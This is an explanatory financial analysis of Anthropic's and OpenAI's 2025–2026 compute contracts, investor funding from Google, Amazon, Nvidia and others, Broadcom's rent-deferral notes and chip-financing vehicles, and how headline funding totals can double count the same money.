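Two of the minimums rose while Anthropic was preparing to list. Google's went from $114.5 billion in the first filing to $121.3 billion a week later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Microsoft's went from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares company filings.

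The contracts with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, look about as large as Google's, but Anthropic can end them far sooner. They cover Nvidia chips and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The periods in which neither side may cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the last contract ended in June, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel, so it could end Anthropic's access just as soon.

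Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, from Google and at least one other provider for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, but left that estimate out of its table of commitments because the final bill is so uncertain. Press reports had earlier put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, and Zinner could not tell whether that figure covered the same agreements as the minimum.

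Anthropic's commitments totalled $900.9 billion in the table in the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts because it covers only the deals on its own list. It marks $441.7 billion of them as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contracts on the same list have no disclosed cancellation terms, so readers can compare the two labs' totals but not how much each could cancel.

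### What Google and Amazon have paid

In April 2026, news outlets reported that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon up to $25 billion. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, Amazon would pay $5 billion immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic would spend over $100 billion with Amazon in the next decade. The contracts firmly commit Anthropic to spending at least $100 billion, whereas $25 billion is the most Amazon would invest.

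Google first bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under one signed in April. In the October filing, Google still had up to $20 billion of conditional financing outstanding and Amazon up to $15 billion. Together, the share purchases and conditional financing account for $30 billion of Google's $40 billion and $20 billion of Amazon's $25 billion.

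The other $15 billion very probably arrived in May, in Anthropic's Series H funding round. Anthropic (2026) announced that the $65 billion round included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud providers, with $5 billion of it from Amazon. The remaining $10 billion is exactly what is missing from Google's total. This $15 billion was probably separate from the spring share purchases, although those also came to $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon. Amazon's accounts put its investment in Anthropic at $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In 2023 and 2024 Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion, so it must have added $10 billion in 2026, and its spring purchase explains only $5 billion of that.

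Google then paid another $10 billion in November. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it the option to buy that much stock alongside the public offering, and it did so in full, reducing the conditional financing by the same amount.

| $ billion | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 40 | 25 |
| Paid in the spring | 10 | 5 |
| Paid in Series H (Google's part inferred) | 10 | 5 |
| Paid at the listing | 10 | 0 |
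| Still conditional | 10 | 15 |

Google has therefore paid three quarters of its headline figure within the year, and Amazon two fifths.

The remaining money from Google depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in some of its compute agreements with third parties. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, which makes this financing look close to cash. Outsiders can't judge how close, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could defer the money tied to the targets while Anthropic still owed Google the minimum, so the financing offers little protection against weak sales.

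Amazon's $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic also blacked out the capacity figures, so it is hard to say whether the pace depends mostly on how fast Amazon builds or on how much Anthropic orders. Either way, each payment comes with more Amazon capacity that Anthropic has to pay for. The arrangement suits a lab whose main worry is paying for growth, but not one that wants a reserve for a bad year.

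Microsoft's investment is the smallest of the three. In November 2025, the month Anthropic signed its Azure contract, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and it bought $1 billion of shares at the listing.

### The same money in two totals

The $65 billion figure for Series H was accurate, and Anthropic disclosed the overlap with earlier commitments in the announcement. But adding funding rounds and partnerships together can count the same money twice. In late May, Series H, Google's $40 billion and Amazon's $25 billion added up to $130 billion. Without the $15 billion overlap, the total was $115 billion, of which $35 billion was still conditional.

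It is harder to show that a published total contains this double counting. PitchBook (2026), a data company that tracks private investment, put Anthropic's total capital at $126.8 billion before the filing. After reading the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave the amount raised as $141 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. PitchBook's total was therefore about $14 billion too low, whereas double counting would have made it too high. One possible explanation is that PitchBook, trying to avoid double counting, treated the spring purchases as part of Series H and left them out. That would lower the total by about $15 billion, as much as double counting would have raised it. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers.

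Anthropic's public offering created another risk of counting the same money twice. Alongside the offering, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, the chipmaker AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the rest. Google's purchase was part of the "up to $40 billion" it announced in the spring, and AMD's was part of a commitment of up to $5 billion made in July. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors links that promise to this purchase, though the companies have not. If the link is right, $22.5 billion of the $26 billion had already appeared in earlier announcements.

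### Amazon's interest-free notes

Amazon made its 2023 and 2024 investments in Anthropic through convertible notes. As of October 2026, Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion on them, interest-free. The notes had not fully converted because the new shares would have raised Amazon's stake above its 12% cap. Google's cap is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, but Amazon chose not to.

*Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Together they convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about 25 times the loan at the offer price. Amazon received about 293 million of those shares at the listing. The rest of the debt became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

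After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. That is above its 12% cap, probably because the cap uses a wider count of shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of 16.1 billion, which lies between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion that would exist if every option, award and note became stock. Without any cap, Amazon would hold 23.6%. In June, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake, at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens.

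Amazon is a lender for the part of the notes that the cap keeps from converting. When the notes mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose a set-off, which subtracts the debt from money that Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon owes such money because it buys Anthropic's models for its own use and products. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic owes $2 billion on the notes at maturity and Amazon owes Anthropic $3 billion for its use of Claude, Amazon would pay $1 billion to settle both debts.

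As long as the shares trade anywhere near their offer price, Amazon would much rather have the stock than its $6.2 billion. The set-off matters if Anthropic runs short of cash. Other lenders would have to wait for payment and might not get all of it, but Amazon could keep money it already held. Anthropic would lose that income while it was struggling to pay its bills. EconoTimes reported that cloud marketplaces, through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Because so much of its revenue comes through these shareholders, Anthropic has little room to dispute a debt with them.

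The cloud providers hold mainly Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, Microsoft had a veto. Amazon and Google would have to use their contracts with Anthropic to influence it.

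The sections of a prospectus that list major holders and related parties go by voting shares. Amazon and Google have no votes, so they are left out, as *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes. A reader who checks only those sections would miss the largest such ties.

### How much of the money was cash

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that its investors paid mainly in cash. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in cash. That balance can't include cloud credits, and customers can't have supplied it, because by mid-2026 Anthropic's lifetime free cash flow was still not positive, according to PitchBook. Its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. Even if all of that is still in the bank, investors must have paid at least $127 billion in cash, so at most about $14 billion, a tenth of the total, came in other forms.

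Anthropic's deals are much closer to cash with a spending promise than to the credits Microsoft gave OpenAI in 2019. The headline figures don't overstate the value of the funding received so far. Most of the doubt is about the funding still to come and what the spending promise costs Anthropic.

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google and Amazon are much larger than their investments in it, which weakens the common criticism that the two companies are mainly buying their own sales. Google's $30 billion in 2026 is a quarter of the minimum Anthropic must spend with it, and Amazon's $18 billion is a sixth. Anthropic has to find the rest from customers and other investors. Still, if the minimums are spread evenly over the contracts, they come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon, by Sean's calculation. Each provider would then collect as much from Anthropic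 within two years as it has put in, though it would have to build and run the machines to earn it.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own backlog was about $10.8 billion at the end of June, while its suppliers can expect $70.7 billion from it in the twelve months after September. Anthropic told investors in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

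At the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what falls due in the following year. Mowshowitz emphasizes this, listing "Anthropic has spent very little money" among his main conclusions from the filing.

By a rough calculation, if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be about $20 billion short by the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. At that rate Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, about $163 billion less than its $451.6 billion of purchase and lease commitments. Its cash, all the proceeds of the public offering and the suppliers' $26 billion add up to $239 billion, which would cover that gap and leave about $76 billion for all other costs over more than four years. Those costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter,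 excluding compute and a one-off charge for matching employees' donations, and would total $96 billion at the same pace.

On these assumptions, Anthropic would run short of money around 2030, or somewhat later if it pays a good part of its staff costs in shares. Its money would also last longer if the commitments include the full SpaceXAI contracts, because it could cancel those. It would run short sooner if some of the proceeds of the offering went to existing shareholders who sold stock. This estimate leaves out price cuts, which may be the bigger danger. Anthropic warned in the filing that it might have to charge less for its models, which would reduce its revenue even if customers used Claude as much as before.

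Zero growth is a harsh assumption for a company whose revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that he plans compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he sees about a 90% chance that growth will be faster. He also defended committing early, arguing that a lab short of capacity loses customers to competitors.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows what can happen when a lab orders too little compute in advance. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the change mainly to the $2.0 billion donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year deals. The short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's bill for compute and infrastructure.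 Committing to minimums is a way to avoid such prices, and Anthropic would presumably have signed for more if it could have foreseen its sales.

### Several suppliers instead of one

In November 2023, OpenAI had one cloud host and no alternative. Anthropic has spread its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic runs these chips "as a single, fungible pool". Amazon remains its primary cloud provider and training partner. But if a supplier raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic's business would not stop, because it could move some of the work elsewhere and can sell Claude on all three major clouds.

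Using more than one host is probably the best protection a lab can have without building its own data centres. It also gives Anthropic bargaining power, because Google and Amazon each know that the other would welcome the order. But it requires extra engineering, because software tuned for one kind of chip has to be adapted for another.

The minimums reduce this benefit, however, because Anthropic can shift only the spending that exceeds them. The three minimums average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of $39 billion. If its needs stayed at that level, it would have only about $5 billion a year to shift between suppliers once all three contracts were running at their average rate. If its needs doubled, it would have about $45 billion. Other fixed obligations lower both figures, including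 payments for the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, which has agreed to take notes in place of rent. Anthropic's freedom to choose among its suppliers thus depends on its growth, and a lab with falling sales could not afford to leave any of them.

The parties also depend on each other unequally. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one year of Anthropic's minimum equals about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Any of the three could lose the contract without much harm to its sales, though Amazon and Google would suffer as shareholders. PitchBook said that if Amazon or Google cut back its commitment, Anthropic's revenue and shareholder base would be affected at the same time.

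There are also few suppliers to choose from further up the supply chain. In its risk factors, Anthropic names TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, in connection with its reliance on Taiwan. It also names Micron as one of only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. A shortage of chips or memory would affect Anthropic's cloud providers at the same time, so additional hosting contracts would not help.

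## Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip rent

Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on its TPUs, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Anthropic can use the loan only to defer rent on AI chips, and the deferred rent becomes an interest-bearing debt to Broadcom. Anthropic published the contract in October 2026 as an exhibit to its prospectus. Its deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in mostly cash, but this one is entirely in kind.

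### From rent to debt

Under an equipment lease, an Anthropic subsidiary rents computing equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. The rent totals $125.2 billion over five years, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. A second contract, a Note Purchase Agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, lets Anthropic cover a fee by issuing a note to Broadcom. The notes can pay only for the lease, and Rijo points out that the contract rules out any payment in cash.

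Suppose a $1 billion fee falls due. Anthropic gives Broadcom a $1 billion note instead of cash, and Broadcom treats the fee as paid. Anthropic has used the chips and now owes Broadcom $1 billion.

Broadcom can also bring in a financing partner. If the partner bought the notes, Broadcom would get cash at once and the partner would wait for repayment, but Anthropic would still receive nothing it could spend elsewhere.

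Anthropic said in its filing that it didn't expect to issue any notes before its listing. Anthropic (2026) had announced in April that the new TPU capacity would start coming online in 2027, so there was probably little rent to defer before then.

### What waiting costs

The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period" as defined in the contract. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the principal instead of collecting it from Anthropic in cash, so the next quarter's interest is slightly larger.

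Amount owed = rent deferred × (1 + annual rate ÷ 4)^(number of quarters)

On $1 billion of rent at 9%, interest is $22.5 million in the first quarter. In the second quarter, it is 2.25% of $1.0225 billion, or about $23 million.

| Time since the note was issued | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

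The full facility would cover about a third of the rent. If the rent were the same every quarter, it would be about $6.3 billion, and $42 billion would last less than seven quarters. Suppose Anthropic paid with notes from the first quarter until it reached the limit, then switched to cash, and no note fell due before the lease ended. At the end of the lease, it would have paid $83.2 billion in cash and would owe Broadcom about $60 billion, provided the interest didn't count towards the $42 billion limit. If it spread the notes evenly over the five years instead, it would owe about $52 billion.

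These terms are much harsher than those of Amazon's interest-free notes. They are also odd for a company with more than $130 billion in hand. Paying the rent from that money would make more sense unless Anthropic could earn more than 9% by using it elsewhere or wanted to keep it in reserve.

### Shares, collateral and default

The notes are convertible, so Broadcom might be repaid in Anthropic stock that has risen in value. Its gain would depend on the conversion price. According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its published contracts, along with the price per chip pod (a group of TPUs wired together to work as one machine). US securities rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and not material to investors.

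The pod price matters because a high rent would act as hidden interest. If Broadcom charged 10% more than a cash customer would pay for the same equipment, $1 billion of deferred rent would buy about $909 million of computing. Anthropic would still owe $1.31 billion after three years, so its interest rate would be about 12% rather than 9%.

Broadcom also has some cash collateral. In April 2026 Anthropic deposited money in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more, according to KSL. Anthropic made the deposit months before it expected to defer any rent.

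Anthropic might not be able to rely on the facility in a crisis. It warned investors that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its remaining lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to cover them. A lab that missed payments because its sales had collapsed might then owe years of rent at once, in cash.

Anthropic named "potential conflicts of interest" as a risk too, because Broadcom both supplies the hardware and finances it. Broadcom is now also a shareholder, having bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing. A dispute over late or faulty equipment would put Anthropic in conflict with the lender it relied on to defer the rent.

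### The case for paying later

A lab has to install chips before they can earn anything, and in March 2026 Anthropic was much smaller than when it listed. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites reports that its first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion. The average quarterly rent under the Broadcom lease is $1.5 billion more than that. A lender looking only at that quarter would be very unlikely to have approved the lease. By the third quarter, revenue had reached $17.0 billion.

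Deferring rent lets the lab time its payments to match its sales. In a hypothetical example, a lab defers $1 billion of rent for a year and earns $1.4 billion from the chips. It repays $1.09 billion and has $310 million left for its other costs. If the chips earn only $900 million, it is $190 million short. The notes therefore suit a lab that is sure of its demand but has not yet collected the revenue.

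The lab could instead have sold shares to pay the rent, but this can cost a fast-growing company much more. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, a figure that included $65 billion of new money. Shares sold in February to pay $1 billion of rent would have been worth more than $2 billion three months later. By comparison, 9% a year looks cheap, although the conversion right could give Broadcom some of the same gain.

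According to KSL, Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, and Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips that year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a massive scale and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co worried about "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

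### Companies that exist to own chips

Broadcom also helps Anthropic get chips through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold one group of assets. Each vehicle borrows from outside lenders, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the rent. Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market.

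The asset managers Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first of these vehicles in the spring of 2026 to buy Google's TPUs. Smalera had found no public confirmation of the deal as of 3 June, but on 9 June Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced a $35 billion transaction for more than one gigawatt of capacity (Apollo, 2026). The deal closed that month (Forkast). Broadcom then disclosed a related guarantee in its quarterly report, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

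The vehicle raised its money in layers. The sizes below come from press reports and differ slightly between them.

| Layer, from first to last in line for repayment | Approximate size | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|
| Senior A1 notes | $6 billion | Yes |
| Senior A2 notes | $24 billion to $25 billion | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion to $4.6 billion | No |
| Owners' equity | $0.8 billion | No |

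If Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed all its debt, and the used chips sold for $15 billion, the owners would lose their $0.8 billion and the B noteholders would lose everything. The senior noteholders would receive the $15 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion or so. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That figure grows as the equipment arrives and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent, and Broadcom could recover some of any loss by taking over the lease or selling the machines. Cape Fear Advisors notes that no filing shows what such specialised chips would fetch second-hand.

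The senior lenders could therefore rely on Broadcom's credit, but buyers of the B notes had to trust Anthropic. Semafor reported that Anthropic resisted giving prospective lenders detailed financial information, and that some turned down the B notes for that reason. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, called the backstop a risky way for Broadcom to increase its sales. Broadcom had told investors in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

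Anthropic's accounts would show its obligation to pay rent but not the vehicle's loans, which are not Anthropic's debt. Under US accounting rules, a company that leases equipment must record the present value of the rent as a liability. Forkast therefore goes too far when it describes the vehicle as keeping the hardware entirely off Anthropic's balance sheet.

By August Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion for further chips, according to Dina's *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the parties announced the result, a second vehicle with $63 billion of financing. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, whose holders have first claim on the chips, and Blackstone is committing money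 to the second-lien debt, whose holders get what is left. Broadcom is supporting the value of the chips up to the amount of the first-lien debt. The money is committed, but chip deliveries don't start until 2027.

The new vehicle will buy chips for the capacity agreement that Broadcom announced earlier in the year, and it will need cash rent to repay its lenders. If Anthropic can use the notes for rent on those chips, someone else must supply the cash, most likely Broadcom or its financing partner. Broadcom would then be lending Anthropic the rent it owes to the vehicle, whose debt Broadcom also supports. Despite the contracts in between, most of the risk that Anthropic can't pay would remain with Broadcom, the chip supplier.

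### How to count the $42 billion

Until Anthropic issues a note, the facility is an optional payment plan. Anthropic has raised nothing through it and owes nothing on it, apart from the cash it must keep in the restricted account. A note is a debt once issued. If it converts into shares, the deferred rent becomes an investment in Anthropic, much as if Broadcom had accepted stock for the use of its chips.

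A tally of money raised should therefore add nothing for the facility when the parties sign it. If the tally includes debt, it should list each note at the amount of rent the note covers, in a column separate from cash. If it includes only share sales, it should add nothing until a note converts. When a three-year-old note for $1 billion of rent converts, the tally should add $1 billion, because the other $310 million of the balance is interest and did not pay for computing.

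The facility has some value before then because it lets Anthropic borrow at a known rate. If other lenders would charge Anthropic 12%, also compounded quarterly, deferring $1 billion for three years at 9% would save it about $84 million in today's money. On the full $42 billion, the saving would be about $3.5 billion, or a twelfth. If Anthropic could borrow elsewhere at 9% or less, the facility would be worth little except as insurance against a shortage of credit.

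The two vehicles raise a different problem, because they borrowed the money and Anthropic did not. Their $98 billion can reasonably be counted in a total for AI infrastructure finance, but including it in Anthropic's funding would treat the cost of equipment Anthropic rents as money it raised. Adding Broadcom's $42 billion brings the sum to $140 billion, close to the $141 billion that Mowshowitz counted as raised by Anthropic before its listing. A tally that included this $140 billion could therefore double Anthropic's apparent funding, even though the company would have no more cash.

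A list of Anthropic's spending commitments can contain the same error. The $125.2 billion of rent already includes whatever Anthropic pays with notes, so adding the $42 billion would count that rent twice. Only the interest on the notes is an extra cost.

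## OpenAI's $110 billion round and Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Five months later, it joined OpenAI's $110 billion funding round with $30 billion. Amazon made the round's largest commitment, $50 billion, most of which was conditional, and had paid it in full by August 2026. OpenAI agreed to use far more computing from Nvidia and Amazon than their investments would buy.

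### The letter of intent

A letter of intent records what two companies plan to agree on, usually without binding either to complete the deal. On 22 September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it had signed one with OpenAI. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The first gigawatt would be deployed in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI systems.

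In effect, the plan had ten tranches of $10 billion, each tied to a very large chip order. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, an investor note from autumn 2025, put the full cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia would receive about $35 billion of that and put $10 billion back into OpenAI, which would have to find the other $40 billion to $50 billion elsewhere.

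Nvidia could have paid for the shares with its profit on the chips. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, $35 billion of sales leaves about $26 billion after production costs.

Press coverage soon dropped the qualifications. Within a week, Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, wrote that Nvidia "is investing $100 billion into OpenAI". In its November quarterly report, quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia told investors there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. On 2 December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told a conference that the two companies still had not completed a definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Kress added that the $500 billion of chip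 orders Nvidia had announced did not include the OpenAI plan, according to Deep News' *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* (2025). On 1 February 2026 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time", according to Fortune (2026).

The latest public figure for Nvidia's investment was $100 billion for 158 days, until OpenAI announced the $30 billion on 27 February. For roughly the last three months of that period, Nvidia was telling investors not to rely on the $100 billion figure. OpenAI did not mention it in the February announcement, so readers could not tell from the announcement that the new figure replaced it. Anyone who added the two would have credited Nvidia with $130 billion, more than four times what it had agreed to pay.

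### The $110 billion

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and mentioned no conditions. Amazon said in its press release that it would start with $15 billion and invest the other $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". At most $75 billion of the $110 billion, or 68%, therefore came without announced conditions.

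Some reports treated the whole sum as money received. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* said OpenAI had "closed" the round and described the investment as cash, although it also noted the conditions. Even Amazon's first $15 billion was not due until 31 March.

OpenAI gave no payment dates for the other two investors, but Nvidia almost certainly paid in instalments. By the figures in its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026), it added a net $17.9 billion of shares in private companies between late January and 26 April. Adding back the $7.2 billion it received from selling shares of any kind in the first half of its fiscal year brings the total to $25.1 billion. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, Nvidia still had about $5 billion to pay after April.

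On 26 July 2026 Nvidia had $25 billion of equity commitments outstanding, "subject to certain contingencies". It did not name the recipients. Some of the money may have been meant for Anthropic, since Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares at that lab's listing in November, and some may have been meant for OpenAI.

| Investor | Headline figure | Payment | Computing announced the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
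| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion due on 31 March, $35 billion paid between April and the end of July | $100 billion more on AWS, including 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Dates not announced, probably in instalments | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Dates not announced | None |

The round later grew to $122 billion as other investors joined. Two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, account for 66% of that total. Adding the $122 billion to the $730 billion pre-money valuation gives a valuation of $852 billion, which includes $35 billion that Amazon did not yet have to pay. Without that money, the valuation would have been $817 billion on the same terms.

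A funding round can also include money that never reaches the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) cited a report that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company, might sell several billion dollars of its shares to investors as part of the round. The Foundation would keep the proceeds, so if the headline figure included them, OpenAI would have less to spend than the figure implies.

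### Amazon's conditions

The $35 billion reportedly depended on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, according to The Decoder and RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round*. Amazon's filings confirm the first condition but neither confirm nor rule out the second.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies must file after important events, described two ways the purchase could happen. Amazon could buy some or all of the shares at any time. It had to buy any remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

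The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), gives the number of shares, but Amazon blacked out the milestones, which may include AGI. It also blacked out a condition headed "Commercial Agreements" and a set of "Specified Events" that could delay or end its obligation to invest. Under the unredacted terms, that obligation would also end if OpenAI and AWS validly ended the collaboration agreement they had signed the same day. OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep the cloud partnership going until Amazon had paid.

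The contract gave Amazon something closer to an option than "conditional investment" suggests. Dividing the $35 billion by the 50.9 million shares gives a price of $687.69, the same as for the first $15 billion. Amazon could buy at that price until the end of 2028, even if investors later valued OpenAI much more highly. OpenAI could make Amazon pay only if a milestone or a listing occurred and the other conditions held, including that OpenAI was not bankrupt and had no sale pending.

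Amazon paid the $35 billion within about five months, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say which milestones, if any, had triggered the payments.

Amazon may have chosen to buy early, which would have protected it from losing the fixed price if the collaboration broke down. The payment is not evidence that OpenAI achieved AGI. It covered only part of the shares, which fits a voluntary purchase, since a milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. But the contract also allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares if the law prevented it from buying the rest, so a milestone followed by a regulatory delay would also have led to a partial first payment.

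Amazon's investment was cash, because the contract requires payment in US dollars, which rules out cloud credits. The headline figure became accurate only after five months. Nvidia's $100 billion figure never became accurate, and a reader could have seen from the documents in September 2025 that Nvidia had signed no contract obliging it to pay.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI and AWS had signed a $38 billion contract in November 2025. On the day of the funding announcement, they extended it by $100 billion over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. OpenAI will use at least 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS became the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage AI agents. OpenAI also agreed to develop models for Amazon's own products.

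Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals 36% of the $138 billion in OpenAI's two AWS contracts, while its $18 billion investment in Anthropic is about 16% of Anthropic's minimum spending commitment. Amazon invested more than twice as much per dollar of orders to win the business of OpenAI, which was already bound to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The companies haven't published what OpenAI would owe AWS if it needed less capacity, so its $100 billion contract may be less firm than Anthropic's minimum.

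OpenAI and Amazon had to design their deal around Microsoft's rights. Azure was still the exclusive host for "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, in which the model keeps no record of earlier requests. OpenAI and Amazon said they would build a "stateful" service, which keeps a record of a customer's earlier work, and run it on AWS. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the terms of their partnership were unchanged. The distinction between stateless and stateful services lost most of its importance in April, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights.

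OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia was for 3 gigawatts of inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity. If each gigawatt brought Nvidia $35 billion, as UBS had estimated, the 5 gigawatts would bring it $175 billion, nearly six times its investment. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested $100 billion and received $350 billion from 10 gigawatts. The new terms were therefore better for Nvidia, which invested less than a third as much for half the gigawatts. The comparison is rough because inference systems may cost more or less than the systems UBS assumed.

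The $100 billion and the $175 billion shouldn't be added together because some of the same spending may be included in both. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia's systems from cloud providers, and if AWS supplies some of them, OpenAI's payments to AWS also cover what AWS paid Nvidia for the chips.

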